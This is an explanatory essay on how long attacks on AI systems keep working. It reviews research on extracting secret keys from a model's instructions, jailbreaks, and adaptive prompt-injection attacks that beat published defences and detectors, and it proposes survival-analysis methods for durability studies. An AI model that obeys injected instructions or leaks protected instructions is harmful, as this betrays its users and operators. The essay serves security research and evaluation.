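*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) describes a related pitfall, lab-only evaluation, in which researchers test a system only in the laboratory and don't discuss its practical limits. More than half of the 30 papers it reviews, all from the previous ten years, have this pitfall at least in part. In a survey of the papers' authors, 92% of those who answered agreed that it was common in security research.

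Most of these 30 papers used machine learning for security, for example to detect malware, so they are evidence about a neighbouring field. One of the examples does concern time, because many studies of website fingerprinting (working out from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting) covered only a short period.

### Papers that don't name the version

Researchers can't properly repeat a test without knowing which model it used. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audited 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Some studied attacks on language models, and others used the models for tasks such as finding bugs. In 73.6% of the papers, the description wasn't precise enough to identify the model, and none of those papers acknowledged the problem. In 47.2%, at least some conclusions seemed to extend to models the researchers hadn't tested.

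Evertz and colleagues tested how much the success of attacks depends on the model's version. They put a secret key in the model's instructions and used 16 kinds of attack to try to extract it, making 1,000 attempts on each version that OpenAI still offered. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 version.

So the newer version was more than three times as easy to attack. The November version also stopped most of the public jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. Those were different attacks, and some may or may not have started working again in January, but an attacker who had discarded his prompts in November would not have found out.

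Downloaded models vary too, because people often compress them to run on smaller computers. The same attacks succeeded 15% of the time against one compressed copy of CodeLlama 7B and 58% of the time against another that was compressed to the same degree but came from a different source. If a paper gives only the name "CodeLlama 7B", readers can't tell which copy it refers to.

### Why few researchers test again

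Retesting a closed product can show that an attack has stopped working, but often not why. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an attack that changed certain characters to make Google Translate produce wrong translations. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepares the text. If the attack failed a year later, they wouldn't know whether retraining or a small bug fix had ended it. The researchers who tested stickers on cars had a similar problem because they could see only the dashboard.

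Confidentiality agreements typically protect such systems, and researchers may need permission to attack them. One of the 88 papers explains what its researchers had to do before testing the object recognition in real cars. Apruzzese and colleagues think most researchers couldn't arrange a similar experiment.

Ethical obligations also make it hard to measure how long an attack would last. Researchers who find a serious weakness should tell the company, and the company should fix it. Google fixed the weakness after the Gmail study, so nobody knows how long that attack would have survived ordinary updates.

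Repeated tests also cost money. Resending a fixed text is cheap, but somebody has to judge the answers, and testing one jailbreak every month for a year on 20 configurations, with 100 requests and ten tries each, produces 240,000 of them. Rebuilding an attack for each new version can cost far more. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that one well-known automated method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short piece of text. They consider human testers more effective but expensive to use on a large scale.

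Sometimes a model is withdrawn before anyone can retest it. Shen and colleagues ran their jailbreaks on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI no longer offered either version when Evertz and colleagues ran their tests, so their comparison couldn't include them.

The last reason is that researchers may get little credit for a retest. Apruzzese and colleagues say that reviewers typically see more novelty in attack papers, because each has a new kind of attacker or a new field of application. A report that last year's attack no longer works has neither. This is only indirect evidence, since none of these audits counted the retests that reviewers rejected. Some retests do get published. NDSS, one of the four conferences in the audit, accepted the study in which 28 of 30 sticker attacks failed on commercial cars.

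### The case for worst-case tests

Most researchers who test one known model want to know whether a defence can withstand an attacker who understands it. A test with a fixed set of old attacks can't measure that.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender can keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system, but can't reasonably expect the whole design to stay secret.

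Claiming that a defence is robust means claiming that no attack of a certain kind will beat it. One successful attack disproves this, but the failure of older attacks does little to support it, because they were designed and tuned for other defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, using attacks adapted to them.

Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge of the system will also hold against one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

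*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that the easier kind of test can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

A defence called Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and a similar one. An automated search that kept adjusting its attack text succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors let through 71% of attacks.

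More than 500 people also took part in an online contest. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every task.

According to Nasr and colleagues, fixed attacks make defences look good because developers often use known attacks to design or train them. A test with similar attacks mostly shows that the defence has learned those examples, but real attackers will try different ones. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

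Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that this standard has become too strict for defences and too lenient for attacks. In their view, reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect but accept attacks that require implausible access. They discuss a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to a patient's records among decoy requests. When the attacker had the full access logs, the decoys escaped detection 100% of the time. With about 30% of the logs, they escaped detection 25% of the time.

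Even 30% would be about 24,700 requests a week, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would know of only about 140. Their estimate is rough because it assumes one request per patient, but it supports their point that an attack can depend heavily on knowledge few attackers have.

This is a good reason to test weaker attackers too, but the worst-case test is still just as useful to a company choosing a defence. The company can't know in advance who will study its system, and anyone who does may share the results.

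### A different question

In a worst-case test, researchers keep the defence the same and look for the best attack. In a test of coverage, they keep the attack the same and try it on many defenders. To measure durability, they would keep the attack the same and retest it over time.

Suppose three defences are equally common, and each falls to a different one of three attacks. A worst-case test would correctly show that all three defences are broken. But an attacker who has to choose one attack without knowing which defence he faces would have only a one in three chance of success. If he could try all three attacks without getting caught, he would always succeed.

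Knowing that some attack can beat a defence doesn't tell us how long that attack will keep working or whether it will work on anyone else's system. However, a defence that no attack can beat will also stop every old attack.

Both figures for Prompt Sandwiching are therefore useful, since the 1% is closer to what an attacker would achieve by reusing a public attack and the 95% applies to an attacker who can keep adjusting the text. Neither figure measures how often a text that worked against Prompt Sandwiching also works against a different defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned their attacks separately for each defence, and they say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break.

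The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. The automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked. But in both cases the search could adjust its text over many rounds, which someone who plants an instruction in a web page can't do.

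Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a test should decide its method. For example, they say that a study of how to protect one spam filter from outsiders would look very different from a study of the worst that could happen to a self-driving car. They are more critical of tests in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists, because any defence should pass such a test. That criticism applies to a developer who uses the test to claim that a defence is robust, but not to someone who wants to know how long an attack lasts.

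### Survival over ten tries

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. The method seems well suited to measuring how long attacks keep working. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks, but measures "time" as the number of attempts.

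Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating each prompt word for word until the model gave a harmful answer or had resisted ten times. Phi-3 Mini resisted 48% of the prompts through all ten tries, Llama 3.2 resisted 90% and Qwen 3 resisted 93%. These figures help to show what an attacker gains by retrying. They don't measure whether an attack keeps working over months, because the models didn't change and a computer could make all ten tries in one session.

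Phi-3 Mini was most likely to fail in the early tries. A mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce this pattern even if the model's safeguards stayed the same throughout. Topol suggests that the safeguards weaken during this period and that resetting the conversation might help. But if each try starts a new conversation, as his description of single-turn attacks implies, earlier tries can't weaken the safeguards in later ones.

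Suppose half of the prompts succeed on 50% of tries and the other half never succeed. On the first try, 25% of the prompts succeed. Most of the remaining prompts can never succeed, so the success rate among prompts that have not yet succeeded is 17% on the second try and 10% on the third, although no prompt has become less likely to work.

The results also depend on another language model, which judged the answers and disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of a set of test cases.

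### What a durability study would report

The same statistics would work with months instead of tries, using monthly retests like those needed to estimate the half-life of stored jailbreaks. Each result would have to be recorded with the date, the exact model version, any compression, and the instructions and filters around the model. Also sending the plain request each time, without the attack, would help show whether the attack has weakened or the model has become more cautious in general.

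Some attacks will drop out of the study because a company has withdrawn the model. Topol's estimator, named after Kaplan and Meier, allows for this:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the estimated share of attacks still working after t months, dᵢ is the number that fail in month i, and nᵢ is the number still under test just before that month. In this estimate, the risk of failure can vary from month to month, unlike in the half-life formula for stored jailbreaks.

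Suppose 100 attacks work at the start and ten fail in the first month. The researchers then lose access to the targets of another 20, and seven of the remaining 70 fail in the second month. The estimated share still working after two months is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Treating the 20 as failures would give 63%, and treating them as still working would give 83%.

The estimate could be wrong if companies tend to withdraw the models that are easiest to attack. Withdrawing a model also ends the attack for anyone who needs that model, so a study should report withdrawals separately. It should also keep testing attacks that have stopped working, because the GPT-3.5 results suggest that some could start working again.

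To measure coverage, researchers would have to set aside many configurations before building the attack and test on them only after it was finished. With only 20, an attack that works on 12 has an estimated coverage of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The real uncertainty is greater if most of the 20 use related models.

The study should also record whether and when the defender noticed the attack. Eykholt and colleagues found that the queries attackers send to prepare an attack look very different from ordinary use, and that simple checks could stop existing attacks before they started. Attackers who know about those checks might evade them, as OARS did with Blacklight. An outside researcher may learn of detection only when the company suspends an account, so recording it would be much easier with the company's help.

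Finally, when an attack fails, somebody should try to repair it and record the hours, queries and money it takes. If an attack lasts L days on average and takes R days to repair, the share of the time that the attacker has a working version is:

L / (L + R)

An attack that works for 30 days and then takes one day to repair is available 97% of the time. One that works for a year but takes six months to rebuild is available 67% of the time. The first is probably the bigger threat if the attacker can tell when it has stopped working. An altered photo can't be repaired once other people have copied it, so only the time it works before failing (L) matters.
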